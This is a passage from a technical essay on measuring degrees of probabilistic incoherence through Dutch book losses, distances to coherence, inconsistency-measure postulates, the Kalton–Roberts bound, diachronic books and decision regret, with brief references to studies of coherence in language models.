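For neutral/max, the limit on the total gives way to a separate limit of 1 on each $S_i^+ + S_i^-$.

The companion program looks for the repair instead of the bets. Its unknowns are a probability $\pi_w$ for each world and a distance $d$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise } \; & d \\
\text{subject to } \; & -d \;\le\; c_i - \sum_w \pi_w w_i \;\le\; d \quad \text{for every } i, \\
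& \pi_w \ge 0, \qquad \sum_w \pi_w = 1.
\end{aligned}$$

For the absolute distance, each proposition gets its own $d_i$, and the program minimises their sum.

Finger (2016), in *Practical Reasoning, Inconsitency and Modelling*, gives an example with overlapping propositions. An agent has credence 0.5 in A, 0.9 in B and 0.25 in "A and B". The agent is incoherent because the first two credences require a credence of at least 0.4 in "A and B". Moving each credence by 0.05, to 0.45, 0.85 and 0.30, makes them coherent. The maximum distance is therefore 0.05, the absolute distance is 0.15 and the Euclidean distance is about 0.087. An opponent can exploit the incoherence by selling the agent one-dollar bets on A and on B and buying a one-dollar bet on "A and B" from the agent. The agent pays a net 1.15 dollars and gets back at most one dollar, so it is sure to lose at least 15 cents, or five cents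 per dollar of total stakes.

The best stakes also help in repairing credences. De Bona describes an engineer who has collected inconsistent probabilities from several experts and wants to know which of them most affect the degree of inconsistency. The engineer can tell from the stakes, because if a credence rises slightly, the distance changes by that rise multiplied by the stake on the proposition, as long as the same bets remain the opponent's best. With stakes of 1/3 on each candidate, raising any of the three credences by 0.03 raises the maximum distance by 0.01.

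The difficulty is the number of worlds. With $n$ logically independent propositions there are $2^n$ of them, and the betting program needs a constraint for each. Column generation, a standard technique for programs of this shape, starts from a few worlds and brings in others only when they would improve the answer. Finger notes that, among distances of this family, only the absolute and the maximum lead to linear programs that suit the technique, and in 2016 he listed the Euclidean case as an open problem. (Even with column generation, the search can be infeasible for large sets of propositions, for an opponent as much as for an analyst.)

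### Conditional credences

An agent with conditional credence $d$ in A given B will trade called-off bets on A at the price $d$. If the true distribution were $\pi$, a one-dollar bet of this kind would have an expected value of

$$\pi(A \wedge B) - d\,\pi(B).$$

For a fixed $d$ this is linear in $\pi$, so an opponent can still find the best bets with a linear program. But the coherent set is no longer convex. Suppose one agent has credence 1 in B, in "A and B" and in A given B, and another has credence 0.5 in B and 0 in the other two. Both agents are coherent. Their average has credence 0.75 in B, 0.5 in "A and B" and 0.5 in A given B, which is incoherent because the conditional credence should be 0.5/0.75, or 2/3.

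This matters because step 2 of the proof relied on convexity. Without it, the sure loss need not equal the plain distance from the agent's conditional credences to the nearest coherent ones. De Bona and Finger's equivalence still covers conditional credences, but it uses a modified distance that Nico Potyka had introduced in 2014 to keep the calculation practical. It measures how far the equation $\pi(A \wedge B) = d\,\pi(B)$ is from holding. When $\pi(B)$ is positive, that amounts to

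$$|\pi(A \wedge B) - d\,\pi(B)| \;=\; \pi(B) \times |\pi(A \mid B) - d|,$$

so the gap in a conditional credence counts only in proportion to the probability of the condition.

The weighting can make a large fault look small. Suppose an agent has credence 0.01 in B and conditional credence 0.9 both in A given B and in not-A given B. The conditional credences sum to 1.8, so if B has any probability at all, they must fall by a total of 0.8 to be coherent. The opponent sells the agent a one-dollar called-off bet on each, which loses the agent 80 cents if B is true and nothing if B is false. The opponent then makes the loss certain by also selling the agent an 80-cent bet on B for 0.8 cents. The agent now loses 0.8 cents in every world, so with a largest stake of one dollar, the sure loss is only 0.008 for a fault of 0.8.

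Whether this is a defect depends on what the measure is for. Someone worried about money can reasonably give little weight to bets that will almost certainly be called off. But for someone judging the agent's reasoning, the two conditional credences are about as bad as unconditional credences of 0.9 in both A and not-A, so the sure loss is a poor measure of how bad that reasoning is.

### Which faults should count?

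For unconditional credences, then, choosing a limit on the stakes amounts to choosing a distance, so betting losses and distances are not rival measures of incoherence. We still have to decide which limit to use.

Zynda's ordering compares the coherent parts of agents' credences and uses neither. One agent is more coherent than another if the first is coherent everywhere the second is, and also somewhere the second is not. Julia Staffel objects in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* (2015) that this ignores how large the errors are. An agent with credences 0.5 in q and 0.501 in not-q ranks no higher than one with 0.5 and 0.99, because both are incoherent about the same pair. Zynda had already acknowledged that his account would rate someone very badly if their credences were all slightly off. He said that numerical closeness was a different sense of comparative coherence,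 also worth developing.

Computer scientists found the same problem with measures that count conflicts. Finger gives the example of credences of 0.6 in a proposition and 0.6 in its negation, which contain one conflict. A credence of 0.1 in a contradiction also contains one. Such measures score the two cases as equally incoherent, and would still do so if the credence in the contradiction rose to 0.9.

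Staffel wants a measure of what she calls overall incoherence, which reflects every fault in an agent's credences and the size of each. Neutral/sum is not such a measure. In her example, an agent has credence 0.6 in p, 0.5 in not-p and 0.9 in a tautology. The opponent can exploit the credences in p and not-p, the credence in the tautology, or both. The table shows the results for one-dollar stakes.

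| Bets on | Sure loss | Loss / total stakes | Loss / largest stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and not-p | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| The tautology | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| All three | 0.20 | 0.067 | 0.20 |

Under neutral/sum, the opponent does best to bet on the tautology alone, and the rate is 0.1. The rate would still be 0.1 if the agent corrected the credence in p to 0.5. In what Staffel calls swamping, only the worst Dutch book affects the rate. This happens because the rate for two separate books combined is the sum of their losses divided by the sum of their stakes, which always lies between the two original rates. Adding a milder book to the worst one therefore lowers the rate.

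Swamping is expected when the measure is understood as a distance, because that distance is a maximum. Andrews and Sarkar, who use neutral/sum to test language models, also observe swamping. When they combine separate questions about two stocks, the incoherence of the combined set equals the larger of the two separate figures.

Swamping can also make bad reasoning look like an improvement. Suppose an agent starts with credence 0.9 in a tautology and credence 0.5 in each of ten unrelated propositions and their negations. After some thought, the agent raises the credence in the tautology to 0.91 and the other twenty credences to 0.59. The neutral/sum rate falls from 0.1 to 0.09, even though ten pairs of credences that were coherent are now incoherent. Staffel gives a case in which neutral/sum likewise ranks two sets of credences in the reverse of the intuitive order, and concludes that the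 measure can't be used to evaluate reasoning.

Neutral/max avoids both problems. Its escrow doesn't grow when the opponent adds bets of the same size, so the losses from separate faults add up. Staffel's agent has a rate of 0.2, which drops to 0.1 once the credences in p and not-p are coherent. The rate for the agent with the ten pairs rises from 0.1 to 1.89. Staffel therefore favours neutral/max and the absolute distance that matches it.

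### Agents with different sets of opinions

A total, however, tends to be larger for an agent with more opinions. Suppose Ann has credences only in p and not-p, both 0.9. Ben has credences in a thousand unrelated propositions and their negations, and each pair sums to 1.002. Ann's absolute distance to coherence is 0.8 and Ben's is 2. By this measure, Ben is two and a half times as incoherent as Ann, although he could become coherent by changing each of his credences by only 0.001.

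An incoherent agent can take on a new opinion without increasing the total, by finding the nearest coherent credences and copying the probability they give to the new proposition. Ben's total is high because he has made a thousand small errors. The absolute distance shows how much correcting there is to do, but it is a poor way to compare how well agents with very different numbers of opinions have avoided errors.

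One remedy is to divide by the number of credences, which gives Ann an average error of 0.4 and Ben 0.001. This ranking looks right, but Ann can lower her average without correcting anything. If she also becomes certain of 1,998 simple tautologies, her average falls to 0.0004, and she appears more coherent than Ben. Adding correct opinions leaves the maximum distance at 0.4, but using that measure brings back swamping.

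Staffel's argument is therefore strongest when the propositions stay the same. It supports using neutral/max to compare one agent before and after a piece of reasoning, or two agents who have opinions on exactly the same questions. For agents with different opinions, one could compare only the propositions they share, but some faults appear only when those propositions are combined with the ones left out. Andrews and Sarkar avoid the problem by asking every model the same fixed list of questions. They point out that their measure depends on the list and can rise but never fall as the list grows. The same is true of neutral/max, for a similar reason. More propositions give the opponent more bets to choose from, and the opponent can always ignore the extra bets.

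### Postulates for inconsistency measures

Computer scientists have tried to settle the choice of measure by listing properties that any good one should have. They began with databases of ordinary logical statements, and Matthias Thimm extended the list to probabilities. Three of the postulates are:

- Consistency: the measure is zero exactly when the statements are consistent.
- Independence: removing a "free" statement leaves the measure unchanged. A statement is free if it belongs to no minimal inconsistent set, meaning a set that is inconsistent but becomes consistent when any one member is removed.
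- Continuity: small changes in the probabilities make only small changes in the measure.

De Bona and Finger proved that no measure can satisfy all three of these properties, though they seem harmless. This contradicts a proposition in *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* (2012) that one measure satisfies all three and five others.

An example from De Bona's summary, with fever and cough standing in for its unnamed symptoms, shows why. Three medical experts describe the patients who have a certain disease. One says that at least 60 per cent have a fever and a cough, another that at least 50 per cent have a fever without a cough, and the third that at most 80 per cent have a fever. The first two statements are inconsistent, since together they imply that at least 110 per cent of patients have a fever. The 80 per cent limit is consistent with either of them separately,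 so it belongs to no minimal inconsistent set and is free.

If the figure for fever with a cough falls gradually from 60 per cent to 50, the two statements about coughs contradict each other until it reaches 50, and the 80 per cent limit remains free. Until then, by independence, the measure for all three statements equals the measure for the two about coughs. Those two become consistent at 50 per cent, so by consistency and continuity their measure shrinks to zero as the figure approaches 50, and the measure for all three must shrink with it. But at 50 per cent the three statements are still inconsistent, because the two about coughs require every patient to have a fever and the limit allows only 80 per cent. By consistency, the measure for all three should be above zero there, but by continuity it can't jump.

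De Bona and Finger give up independence, which has the least intuitive appeal of the three. The example shows its flaw. If the engineer invites only the experts on coughs to a meeting, and they compromise on 50 per cent each, the result still conflicts with the limit on fever. The third expert's statement therefore contributed to the inconsistency from the start, even though no minimal inconsistent set included it.

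Their replacement postulate relies on the idea of a repair, which widens the stated ranges of probability just enough to restore consistency, widening none of them unnecessarily. A statement is innocuous if every repair leaves it unchanged, and the new postulate requires only that removing an innocuous statement not change the measure. The limit on fever isn't innocuous, since one possible repair changes the three figures to 50, 40 and 90 per cent. With this replacement, the postulates are compatible, and the absolute, Euclidean and maximum distances all satisfy them, along with infinitely many others.

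So the three repaired postulates rule out crude counts of conflicts but don't favor either neutral/sum or neutral/max. Super-additivity, another postulate on the 2012 list, favors neutral/sum. It requires the measure for two non-overlapping sets of statements taken together to be at least the sum of their separate measures. The absolute distance always satisfies it, because a repair of the combined set has to repair both parts. The maximum distance fails it whenever two separate faults are present. But super-additivity is Staffel's objection to swamping stated as an axiom, and anyone who accepts the maximum distance will reject both.

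### Divergences from information theory

The choice of distance also affects which coherent credences count as nearest, which matters to someone who wants to repair incoherent ones. Potyka and Thimm, for example, repair inconsistent conditional probabilities by moving them to the closest consistent values instead of deleting some of them. The absolute distance is poorly suited to this because it often leaves many nearest points. For (0.6, 0.7, 0.2), lowering all three credences a little can give the same absolute distance as lowering one of them a lot.

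Pettigrew compares two measures for which there is a unique closest set of coherent credences when exactly one of the propositions is true. One is the square of the Euclidean distance. The other is a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A divergence, unlike a distance, need not be the same in both directions. In his example, an epidemiologist has credence 0.5 that the next flu pandemic will occur in 2019 and 0.1 that it will not. Minimizing the squared distance adds the same amount to both credences, giving 0.7 and 0.3. Minimizing the divergence multiplies both by the same factor, giving about 0.83 and 0.17.

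Pettigrew also asks how to combine the opinions of several incoherent experts. One can repair each expert's opinions and then average them, or average first and then repair the result. The two procedures always agree if one uses ordinary averages with squared Euclidean distance, or geometric averages, rescaled to sum to 1, with the divergence. With the other two pairings, they can disagree. Pettigrew acknowledges that this supports one measure over the other only if one already has a reason to prefer one kind of average.

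To choose a measure, Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, begin with a large class of functions that each compare the agent's credence $q$ in a proposition with a candidate probability $p$. The degree of incoherence is the smallest total, summed over all the propositions, that any coherent set of candidate probabilities gives. Because the functions are strictly convex in $p$, exactly one coherent set is nearest to the agent's credences whenever the smallest total is finite. The class excludes the absolute and maximum distances.

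They then examine binary Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(p, q) = p\,(\ln p - \ln q) + (1-p)\,\bigl(\ln(1-p) - \ln(1-q)\bigr),$$

which is the extra surprise that someone with credence $q$ should expect if the true probability is $p$. Capotorti, Regoli and Vattari had already proposed it for correcting incoherent judgments. Its main justification comes from strictly proper scoring rules, each of which generates a divergence of its own, with this one coming from the logarithmic rule.

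They also consider the same function with $p$ and $q$ exchanged, which has a statistical justification. Suppose each credence is a frequency that a different expert observed in a series of independent trials. If the total weights each credence by the number of trials in its series, the nearest coherent probabilities are those that make the observed frequencies most likely.

The two versions can give considerably different probabilities. If one expert assigns an event a probability of 0.5 and another assigns it 0.99, the original version gives about 0.91 and the exchanged version gives the ordinary average, 0.745. Hess and Levine describe the circumstances that suit each version but don't recommend either one overall.

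Both versions treat an error near 0 or 1 as more serious than an equal error in the middle of the scale. Credences of 0.5 and 0.6 in a proposition and its negation sum to 1.1, as do credences of 0.98 and 0.12. Both pairs have an absolute distance of 0.1, and an opponent who can stake up to a dollar on each proposition can take ten cents from either agent. Under the original version, the incoherence is about 0.010 for the first pair and 0.045 for the second. Scoring the second pair as more incoherent seems reasonable if the credences are forecasts, because 0.98 in the proposition implies one failure in fifty, while 0.12 in its negation implies about one in eight.

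The same feature is a drawback at the very ends of the scale. If an agent has credence 0 in a tautology, both versions give an infinite result whatever the agent's other credences are, which is the most extreme form of swamping. Under neutral/max, the same mistake adds exactly 1.

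## Does slight incoherence guarantee only slight losses?

Slight incoherence guarantees only slight losses if we measure the loss against the total stakes. If each of an agent's credences lies within δ of a single coherent set, no Dutch book can guarantee a loss of more than δ dollars per dollar of total stakes. This follows because the neutral/sum rate equals the maximum distance to coherence. For example, if an agent's credences are all within a tenth of a percentage point of coherence, the agent's guaranteed loss on total stakes of ten thousand dollars is at most ten dollars.

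This guarantee does not limit the stakes, the number of bets or how often an opponent can come back. Applying it also requires knowing how far the credences as a whole are from coherence, but an agent can usually check them against only one law of probability at a time.

### Stakes and money put down

If an agent has credence $e$ in a contradiction, its neutral rate of guaranteed loss is $e$, but its rate relative to its own exposure is 1, however small $e$ is. Suppose $e$ is 0.001. If the agent accepts stakes of up to a thousand dollars, it pays one dollar for a thousand-dollar bet on the contradiction and is certain to lose that dollar. If it instead limits its outlay to a thousand dollars, an opponent can sell it a million-dollar bet for a thousand dollars and keep all of it.

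Contradictions are an odd case, but long shots behave in much the same way. Suppose a lottery has a thousand tickets, exactly one of which will win, and the agent has credence 0.006 in each ticket instead of 0.001. Each credence is off by only half a percentage point, but they sum to 6 instead of 1. For each ticket, the opponent sells the agent a bet that pays one dollar if that ticket wins, at a price of 0.6 cents. The opponent collects six dollars and pays one back. The agent loses five dollars, which is only half a cent per dollar at stake but five sixths of what it paid.

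The gap between the two yardsticks depends on the price of the bet. An agent who buys a one-dollar bet for 0.6 cents can lose only 0.6 cents, so a pricing error of half a cent is most of the exposure. For a bet bought at 50 cents, the same error is one per cent of the exposure. If a bookmaker caps the payout on each bet, the stakes are capped too, and the guarantee applies directly. But slight overpricing can cost someone who buys long shots on a fixed budget most of their outlay, because the budget doesn't cap the stakes.

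### Many small faults

An agent has opinions on 100 unrelated yes-or-no questions and gives credence 0.505 to each answer, so its credences in the two answers to each question sum to 1.01. An opponent sells the agent a one-dollar bet on each of the 200 answers, for 101 dollars in total, and pays back 100 dollars because one answer to each question is correct. The agent is certain to lose a dollar, although this is only 0.005 per dollar of total stakes.

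An agent that is certain of both q and not-q also loses a dollar when it buys one-dollar bets on both. Neutral/max divides the loss by the largest stake, so under this measure a hundred small faults are exactly as bad as one outright contradiction. The table compares the highest rates for four agents.

| Agent | Per dollar of total stakes | Per dollar of largest stake | Per dollar of own exposure |
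|---|---|---|---|
| Credence 0.01 in a contradiction | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Credences 0.50 and 0.51 in q and not-q | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 100 questions, every answer at 0.505 | 0.005 | 1 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000 lottery tickets at 0.006 | 0.005 | 5 | 0.83 |

A slightly incoherent agent can lose any amount if the stakes are not capped. For example, an agent with a credence of one in a billion in a contradiction loses a thousand dollars on a bet with a trillion-dollar stake. An argument from slight incoherence to slight monetary losses therefore needs a premise about how much the agent will stake, which the agent's credences don't determine.

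### When every single law nearly holds

The bound so far depends on the agent's distance from coherence, which the agent may have no way to calculate. It can more easily check whether its credences in two incompatible propositions add up to its credence in "one or the other". Suppose it checks every such pair and never finds a discrepancy above Δ. It still isn't obviously close to coherent, because many small discrepancies could accumulate.

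The lottery agent illustrates the worry. Suppose it also has a credence in every group of two or more tickets, and that all of these are exactly right. Its credences in two single tickets sum to 0.012, while its credence in the pair is 0.002, a discrepancy of 0.01. Every other check of whether its credences add up gives a discrepancy of 0.005 or zero. Someone who tried to repair these credences by trusting those for single tickets and adding them up would get 6 for the whole lottery. But the coherent distribution that gives each ticket 0.001 is within 0.005 of every credence the agent has.

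The mathematicians Nigel Kalton and James Roberts proved that there is always such a distribution nearby, in a slightly different sense. Their theorem is about algebras of sets, which are collections closed under complement and union. For credences, this means that an agent with opinions on A and on B also has opinions on "not A" and on "A or B". A function $f$ on an algebra is Δ-additive if $f(\emptyset) = 0$ and

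$$|f(A) + f(B) - f(A \cup B)| \le \Delta$$

for all disjoint $A$ and $B$. The theorem gives a finitely additive signed measure $\mu$, meaning a function that adds up exactly but may take negative values, such that

$$|f(A) - \mu(A)| \le K\Delta \quad \text{for every } A.$$

The constant $K$ is the same for every algebra, whether it has four members or infinitely many.

Nobody knows the exact value of $K$. Kalton and Roberts proved that it is at most 44.5, and Bondarenko, Prymak and Radchenko later lowered this bound to 38.8. Ho and Kania (2026), in *A New Bound for the Kalton-Roberts Constant*, lowered it to 18.70835. Gnacik, Guzik and Kania (2020), in *Approximate Modularity*, proved that $K$ is at least 3. For a related problem, in which the function may be nonzero on the empty set, Feige, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2016), in *Approximate Modularity Revisited*, proved an upper bound of 23.811.

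The proof shows why the bound does not depend on the size of the algebra. Let $M$ be the largest error, in units of Δ, that remains after subtracting from $f$ the additive function nearest to it. Ho and Kania choose a large number $N$ of sets on which the error is close to $M$, falling short of it by $D$ on average, such that no point belongs to more than about a tenth of the sets. They then cut each set into at most four pieces and combine the pieces, up to twelve at a time, into $N/3$ new sets. A result about expander graphs, which are sparse but well-connected networks, ensures that they can do this without combining pieces that overlap.

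Cutting one set into four changes the total error by at most 3, and gluing twelve pieces into one changes it by at most 11. The $N$ original sets had a total error of $N(M - D)$, and each of the $N/3$ new ones has an error of at most $M$. So

$$N(M - D) - 3N \;\le\; \frac{N}{3}M + \frac{11N}{3}, \qquad \text{and hence} \qquad M \le 10 + 1.5D.$$

The argument doesn't use the number of points. A third as many sets have almost the same total error, so the original error per set can't have been large. Ho and Kania make the sets sparse enough by intersecting them, which leaves $D$ at about 6, and they reduce the constant to 18.7 with a second round of cutting and gluing.

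A short step turns the signed measure into a probability distribution. Suppose the agent's credences lie between 0 and 1, with exactly 1 for a tautology, and $\mu$ is within ε of all of them. The negative parts of $\mu$ then total at most ε. Removing them and rescaling the rest to sum to 1 moves each value by at most 2ε. A coherent set of credences therefore lies within $3K\Delta$, or about 56Δ, of the agent's.

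There is a simple bound in the other direction. An opponent who finds a discrepancy of Δ can exploit it with three equal bets, for a rate of Δ/3. If Δ is the largest discrepancy, then

$$\frac{\Delta}{3} \;\le\; \text{neutral/sum rate} \;\le\; 56\,\Delta.$$

An agent that nearly obeys every single law can therefore lose only a little per dollar staked, however many opinions it has.

But the factor of 56 is too large to be of much practical use. If a coherent agent rounds its credences to two decimals, Δ may be as high as 0.01. The theorem then guarantees only that the distance is at most 0.56, while the true distance is at most 0.005. The bound is useful only if Δ is well below 0.018.

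### Errors that add up along a chain

The theorem also requires opinions on the whole algebra, which contains more than a million propositions even with only 20 possible outcomes. If someone has opinions on only some of these propositions, small local errors can add up without limit.

Suppose each line of a 101-line proof follows from the one before. A reader has credence 0.9 in the first line but slightly doubts every step, so their credence drops by 0.005 per line and reaches 0.4 at the last. This caution is natural but incoherent, because a conclusion can't be less probable than a single premise that entails it. An opponent who places one-dollar bets with the reader on two neighbouring lines can guarantee a gain of only half a cent. An opponent who uses the first and last lines instead can sell the reader a one-dollar bet on the first for 90 cents and buy one on the last for 40 cents,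 so the reader is sure to lose at least 50 cents. As a fraction of the total stakes, the guaranteed loss rises from 0.0025 to 0.25.

This doesn't conflict with Kalton and Roberts. If the reader had opinions on the whole algebra, they would have a credence in "the last line is true but the first is false". That credence plus the credence in the first line would have to equal the credence in the last line to within Δ. Since no credence is negative, the credence in the last line could be at most Δ below the credence in the first. An agent with opinions on everything can compare any two propositions directly, however long the chain between them.

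Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, states a general rule for chains of inference. Call 1 minus the credence in a proposition the agent's doubt about it. Suppose that, at each step, the doubt about the conclusion exceeds the total doubt about the premises by at most δ. If each step also uses up to $m$ side premises, each with a doubt of at most ε, then after $n$ steps

$$\text{final doubt} \;\le\; \text{initial doubt} + n(m\varepsilon + \delta).$$

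When δ is zero, this is a classical result by Patrick Suppes and Ernest Adams about coherent agents, who also become less certain as they rely on more premises.

Only the $n\delta$ part reflects incoherence. Suppose the first premise is certain, each of 50 steps uses one side premise with credence 0.99, and δ is 0.005. The final credence may be as low as 0.25, though a coherent agent could go no lower than 0.5. An opponent can guarantee a profit of 25 cents by selling the agent one-dollar bets on all 51 premises and buying one on the conclusion. The stakes total 52 dollars, so the rate of loss is still only about 0.005. For the proof, the rate was 0.25 because the opponent needed only two bets, one at each end.

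### Losses over time

All these books consist of bets made at one moment. An opponent can also exploit the way an agent changes its mind, using a diachronic Dutch book. The idea comes from Paul Teller and David Lewis. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) works out how much an agent can lose to such a book.

Suppose a doctor has credence 0.61 in the morning that a patient has an infection, and a test result will arrive in the afternoon. The doctor considers a positive and a negative result equally likely, and would move to 0.90 after a positive one and to 0.30 after a negative one. These future credences average 0.60, so the doctor expects their credence to fall by 0.01 on average. The fault is this predictable drift, not the large change that either result would cause.

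The opponent makes three trades, each at a price the doctor considers fair at the time. In the morning, the opponent sells the doctor a bet that pays one dollar if there is an infection, and buys from the doctor a contract that pays whatever the doctor thinks the bet is worth that afternoon. When the result is in, the opponent buys the bet back at the new price.

| Doctor's result, in dollars | Test positive | Test negative |
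|---|---|---|
| Morning: buys the bet on infection | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Morning: sells the contract on the afternoon price | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| Afternoon: pays out on the contract | −0.90 | −0.30 |
| Afternoon: sells a bet on infection | +0.90 | +0.30 |
| Total | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The two bets on infection cancel whether or not the patient has one, so the table leaves out their payouts.

To say how much of the agent's wealth is at risk, Reason and colleagues add a rule of bounded liability. At every moment, the agent's wealth must cover the largest possible payments on everything it has sold, with no credit for the bets it holds. Let $D$ be the total variation distance between the agent's current predictions and the average of its expected future predictions, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two assign to any event. The largest sure loss, as a fraction of wealth, is

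$$\frac{D}{1+D}.$$

The doctor's $D$ is 0.01, so with 1,000 dollars the doctor can cover a stake of about 990.10 dollars. The loss is about 9.90 dollars, which leaves exactly enough to pay what the doctor might owe.

No other book can guarantee a larger loss. Suppose the agent starts with wealth 1 and is sure to lose $L$. Every trade was fair by the agent's predictions when it made the trade, so the loss can come only from the morning bets. The agent valued those bets by its current predictions and will later value them, on average, by different ones. These two valuations differ by at most $D$ times the spread between the bets' best and worst payoffs. Under the liability rule, that spread can't exceed the $1 - L$ that the agent will have left. So $L \le D(1 - L)$, which rearranges to $L \le D/(1 + D)$.

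One such loss is slight, but repeated losses compound into a large one. Each round leaves the agent with $1/(1+D)$ of its wealth, so at $D = 0.01$ a hundred rounds leave about 37 per cent. Time isn't essential to this result. Suppose an agent spends all its wealth on pairs of bets that cost 1.01 dollars a pair, then collects a dollar for each pair and starts again. After a hundred rounds it has the same 37 per cent left.

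The assumptions behind the 37 per cent are strong:

- The agent stakes as much as it can cover in every round. If it stakes only one per cent of its wealth each time, it still has about 99 per cent after a hundred rounds.
- There are a hundred separate updates, each with a drift of 0.01. Reason and colleagues define coherence for a particular question, history and set of expected data, so a fault in one place doesn't imply a fault elsewhere.
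- The opponent knows in advance how the agent would react to every possible result, and can find the right bets.
- The agent prices contracts on its own future opinions, and never changes how it updates after losing.

An agent that updates by exact Bayesian conditioning has no such drift. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on evidence given in a conversation. The models did far better when they could reason and run code, and could then closely approximate answers that have no exact formula.

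### Slightly wrong credences in ordinary decisions

Most decisions don't involve an opponent. The agent's credences determine which option it takes. Here too, slight incoherence has small effects in a precise sense.

Let $c_w$ be the agent's credence in world $w$, and let $p$ be a probability distribution whose total absolute distance from $c$ is $d$. Each option $a$ has a utility $u_a(w)$ between 0 and 1 in each world, and the agent takes the option with the highest sum $\sum_w c_w u_a(w)$. Suppose it takes $a$, but $b$ is best according to $p$. The regret, meaning the expected utility that the agent gives up according to $p$, is

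$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_w p_w\bigl(u_b(w) - u_a(w)\bigr) &= \sum_w c_w\bigl(u_b(w) - u_a(w)\bigr) + \sum_w (p_w - c_w)\bigl(u_b(w) - u_a(w)\bigr) \\
&\le 0 + \sum_w |p_w - c_w| \;=\; d.
\end{aligned}$$

The first sum on the right is at most zero because the agent preferred $a$. In the second, no difference in utility exceeds 1, so the choice loses at most $d$. A slight error can reverse the agent's choice only when the two options have nearly equal expected utility under $p$, so choosing the worse one loses little.

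The bound can't be improved in general. If two worlds each have credence 0.5 and $p$ gives them 0.505 and 0.495, then $d$ is 0.01. An agent who has to choose between equal bets on the two worlds is indifferent, and may pick the one that is worse by 0.01.

In some cases the regret is much smaller than $d$. Each of the lottery agent's credences is six times too high, so $d$ is 5 and the bound is useless. But multiplying every weight by six doesn't change which option has the highest weighted sum, so when this agent compares options ticket by ticket, it chooses as a coherent agent would. It loses money to the opponent because it prices each ticket separately against cash, and it gives cash a weight of 1 while its weights for the thousand worlds add up to 6. A book can therefore reveal a fault that has no effect on a whole class of decisions.

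The bound assumes that the agent uses the same weights throughout. Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, gives an example where this matters, taken from earlier work by Kenny Easwaran, Branden Fitelson and James Joyce. Joshua knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads, but his credence is 0.2 in both heads and tails. He can take option F, worth 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if tails, or option G, worth −1 if heads and 6 if tails. If he starts from his credence in heads and treats tails as the remaining 0.8, G is worth 4.6 and F only 3.8, so he takes G. If he starts from his credence in tails and treats heads as the remaining 0.8, G is worth 0.4 and F is worth 3.2, so he takes F, which by the true chances is worth 0.8 less than G.

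The loss is that large because Joshua is very incoherent. If his credences had been 0.495 and 0.495, the two ways of filling in the missing number would have given distributions only 0.02 apart in total, and neither choice could have looked worse than the other by more than 2 per cent of the range of utilities. Konek uses the example to argue more broadly that immunity to Dutch books is a poor measure of how well credences guide action. A conspiracy theorist and a superforecaster can both be perfectly coherent, but the superforecaster will still make far better decisions.

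The inequality supports this, since it holds for any probability distribution $p$, including the true chances. If regret is measured by the true chances, it is at most the total distance between the agent's credences and those chances. That distance measures the agent's accuracy, and an agent can be within 0.01 of some coherent distribution but far from the true chances.

Reason and colleagues found much the same in experiments on models that choose their own data. A common method is to collect whatever data should most reduce the model's uncertainty. Statisticians use several formulas for this reduction interchangeably, because they give the same answer when the model is coherent. An incoherent model's current prediction differs from the average of its future predictions, so formulas that use the first disagree with those that use the second. In simulated classification tasks with eight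 approximate models, two of these formulas led to different choices of data in 26 to 80 per cent of decisions, depending on the model.

Each model's grade was the squared size of the predictable drift divided by the variance of the updates around it. Models with higher grades tended to have more distorted formulas, with a rank correlation of 0.73. But the grade didn't predict how much a model lost when the two formulas disagreed, which depended on how accurate the model was. A transformer and a neural network trained with a method called Bayes by backprop were about equally incoherent, yet when the formulas disagreed, the network lost 0.030 nats, the unit of the logarithmic score, and the transformer lost only 0.0035.

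The loss also depends on how the decision uses the credences. In a simpler test with a linear model, one formula led the model to collect worse data than random selection would have. With another formula, the same model did almost as well as exact Bayesian inference, although its predictions were no more coherent. The effect on the choice depends on how much the drift varies between options, relative to the margin between them. A large drift that is the same for every option barely affects the choice. Reason and colleagues treat incoherence as a sign that decisions may be poor, not as proof that they are.

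### A small loss can hide a large error

For unconditional credences, a small possible loss also implies that the agent is only slightly incoherent. If an opponent can take at most $0.005 per dollar of total stakes, some coherent set of credences differs from the agent's by no more than 0.005 on any proposition. A small absolute error can still be a large relative one, as with the lottery agent, whose credences are within 0.005 of coherent ones but six times too high. We can infer much less from a small possible loss when credences are conditional.

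An engineer has credence 0.01 that a main pump will fail this year (B), and credence 0.005 that it will fail and the backup will start (A and B). Dividing the second by the first gives a conditional credence of 0.5 that the backup will start if the main pump fails, but the engineer's conditional credence is 0.9.

To exploit this, the opponent sells the engineer a one-dollar called-off bet on the backup at 0.9 and a 90-cent bet on the main pump failing, and buys a one-dollar bet on "A and B" from the engineer.

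| Engineer's result, in dollars | Main pump fails, backup starts | Main pump fails, backup does not start | Main pump keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called-off bet on the backup, stake 1 | +0.100 | −0.900 | 0 |
| Bet on failure, stake 0.90 | +0.891 | +0.891 | −0.009 |
| Bet against "A and B", stake 1 | −0.995 | +0.005 | +0.005 |
| Total | −0.004 | −0.004 | −0.004 |

The engineer loses 0.4 cents for sure on stakes that total 2.90 dollars, a rate of about 0.0014, although the gap between the conditional credences is 0.4. The loss per dollar of called-off stake is the gap multiplied by the credence in the condition, so a small loss is compatible with a large gap when that credence is low. To show from this book alone that the gap is below 0.05, we would need to know that the loss is below 0.05 cents. If the credence in failure were one in a million, the loss would have to be below 0.000005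 cents.

A small regret bound also allows a large loss in an unlikely situation. Suppose the main pump does fail, and the engineer can either rely on the backup, which has a utility of 1 if it starts and 0 if it doesn't, or shut the plant down, which has a utility of 0.8. The engineer relies on the backup because they give it a 0.9 probability of starting. If the right probability is 0.5, this choice loses 0.3 in expected utility. At the start of the year, the expected loss from the same mistake is only 0.003, because the engineer will probably never have to make the choice.

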